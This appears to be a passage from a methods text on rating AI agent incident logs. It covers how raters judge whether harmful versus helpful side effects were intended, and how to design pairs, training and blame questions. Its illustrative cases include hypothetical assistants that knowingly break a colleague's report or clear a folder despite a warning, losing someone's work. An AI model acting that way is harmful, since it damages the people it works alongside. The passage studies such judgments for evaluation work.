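This gives 400 answers about harm and 400 about help. If raters called the result a goal or a means in about half of the answers, the margin of error for the gap between harm and help would be about 7 percentage points. The real margin will be somewhat wider, because answers from the same rater or about the same log tend to be similar.

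Ideally, the gap would be close to zero for the plan and foresight questions and large for the question about how bad the result was. The team should also include some cases where the result was clearly the agent's goal and some where the agent could not have foreseen it, to catch raters who give the same answer to everything.

No rater should see both versions of a pair, because comparing them changes people's answers. In *Philosophy's New Challenge*, Pinillos, Smith and colleagues gave 221 students both chairman stories on one sheet, and 48% called the harm intentional but not the help. Among students who read only one story, 78% called the harm intentional and 18% called the help intentional, so at least 60% would have given that pair of answers if seeing both stories made no difference. Only 57% of the students who saw both stories called the harm intentional. A check that showed raters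 both versions would therefore probably underestimate the effect in their normal work.

The same result suggests that raters could be trained by having them compare a harmful case with a matching helpful one before they start. Unlike Kneer and Skoczeń's procedures, this one is supported by evidence from a question about intention. But the improvement was moderate, and the experiment does not show whether it would last through a day of rating.

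A smaller gap also doesn't guarantee better answers. Pinillos and colleagues gave other students three puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong. Among those who solved at least one, 34% called the help intentional if they did the puzzles before reading the story, and 18% if they did them after. About two-thirds called the harm intentional either way. The gap shrank because more students called a benefit nobody was seeking intentional, which would not help a team that wants to know what an agent was aiming at.

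A remark like the chairman's "I don't care at all" could suggest different attitudes in the two versions of a pair, so it is better to show indifference through the agent's actions, such as ranking folders only by size in both versions.

The check is needed for model raters too, since Raimondi and colleagues found a gap in every fine-tuned model they tested. It is easier to run with models than with people, because one model can judge both versions of a pair in separate conversations.

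### When the rating should capture blame

Sometimes a team wants to know how much blame an incident deserves, for example when it decides which failures to fix first or who should be held responsible for the damage. Blame ratings should take harm into account. An assistant that knowingly breaks a colleague's report has done something worse than one that knowingly fixes it, so the two should get different scores.

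According to a review by Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026), in *Mental states*, people judge how *wrong* an act was mainly by what the person wanted and believed, but they give outcomes much more weight when deciding on blame and punishment. A team that wants to assess an agent's decision should therefore ask raters how wrong it was, given what the agent knew. To assess responsibility for an incident, the team should ask how much blame the agent, the developer and the user each deserve.

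Even a blame rating should not depend too much on luck. Suppose two assistants clear the same kind of folder with the same warning in their logs, and one colleague's report is lost while the other's survives because that colleague kept a copy. Most of Kneer and Skoczeń's participants blamed the lucky and unlucky farmers equally when they saw both cases together. Raters can blame both assistants for accepting a likely harm and record the actual damage separately.

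Raters should also answer the question about the agent's plan before they rate blame, so that a high blame rating doesn't influence what they say about the agent's aims. The German survey used the reverse order.
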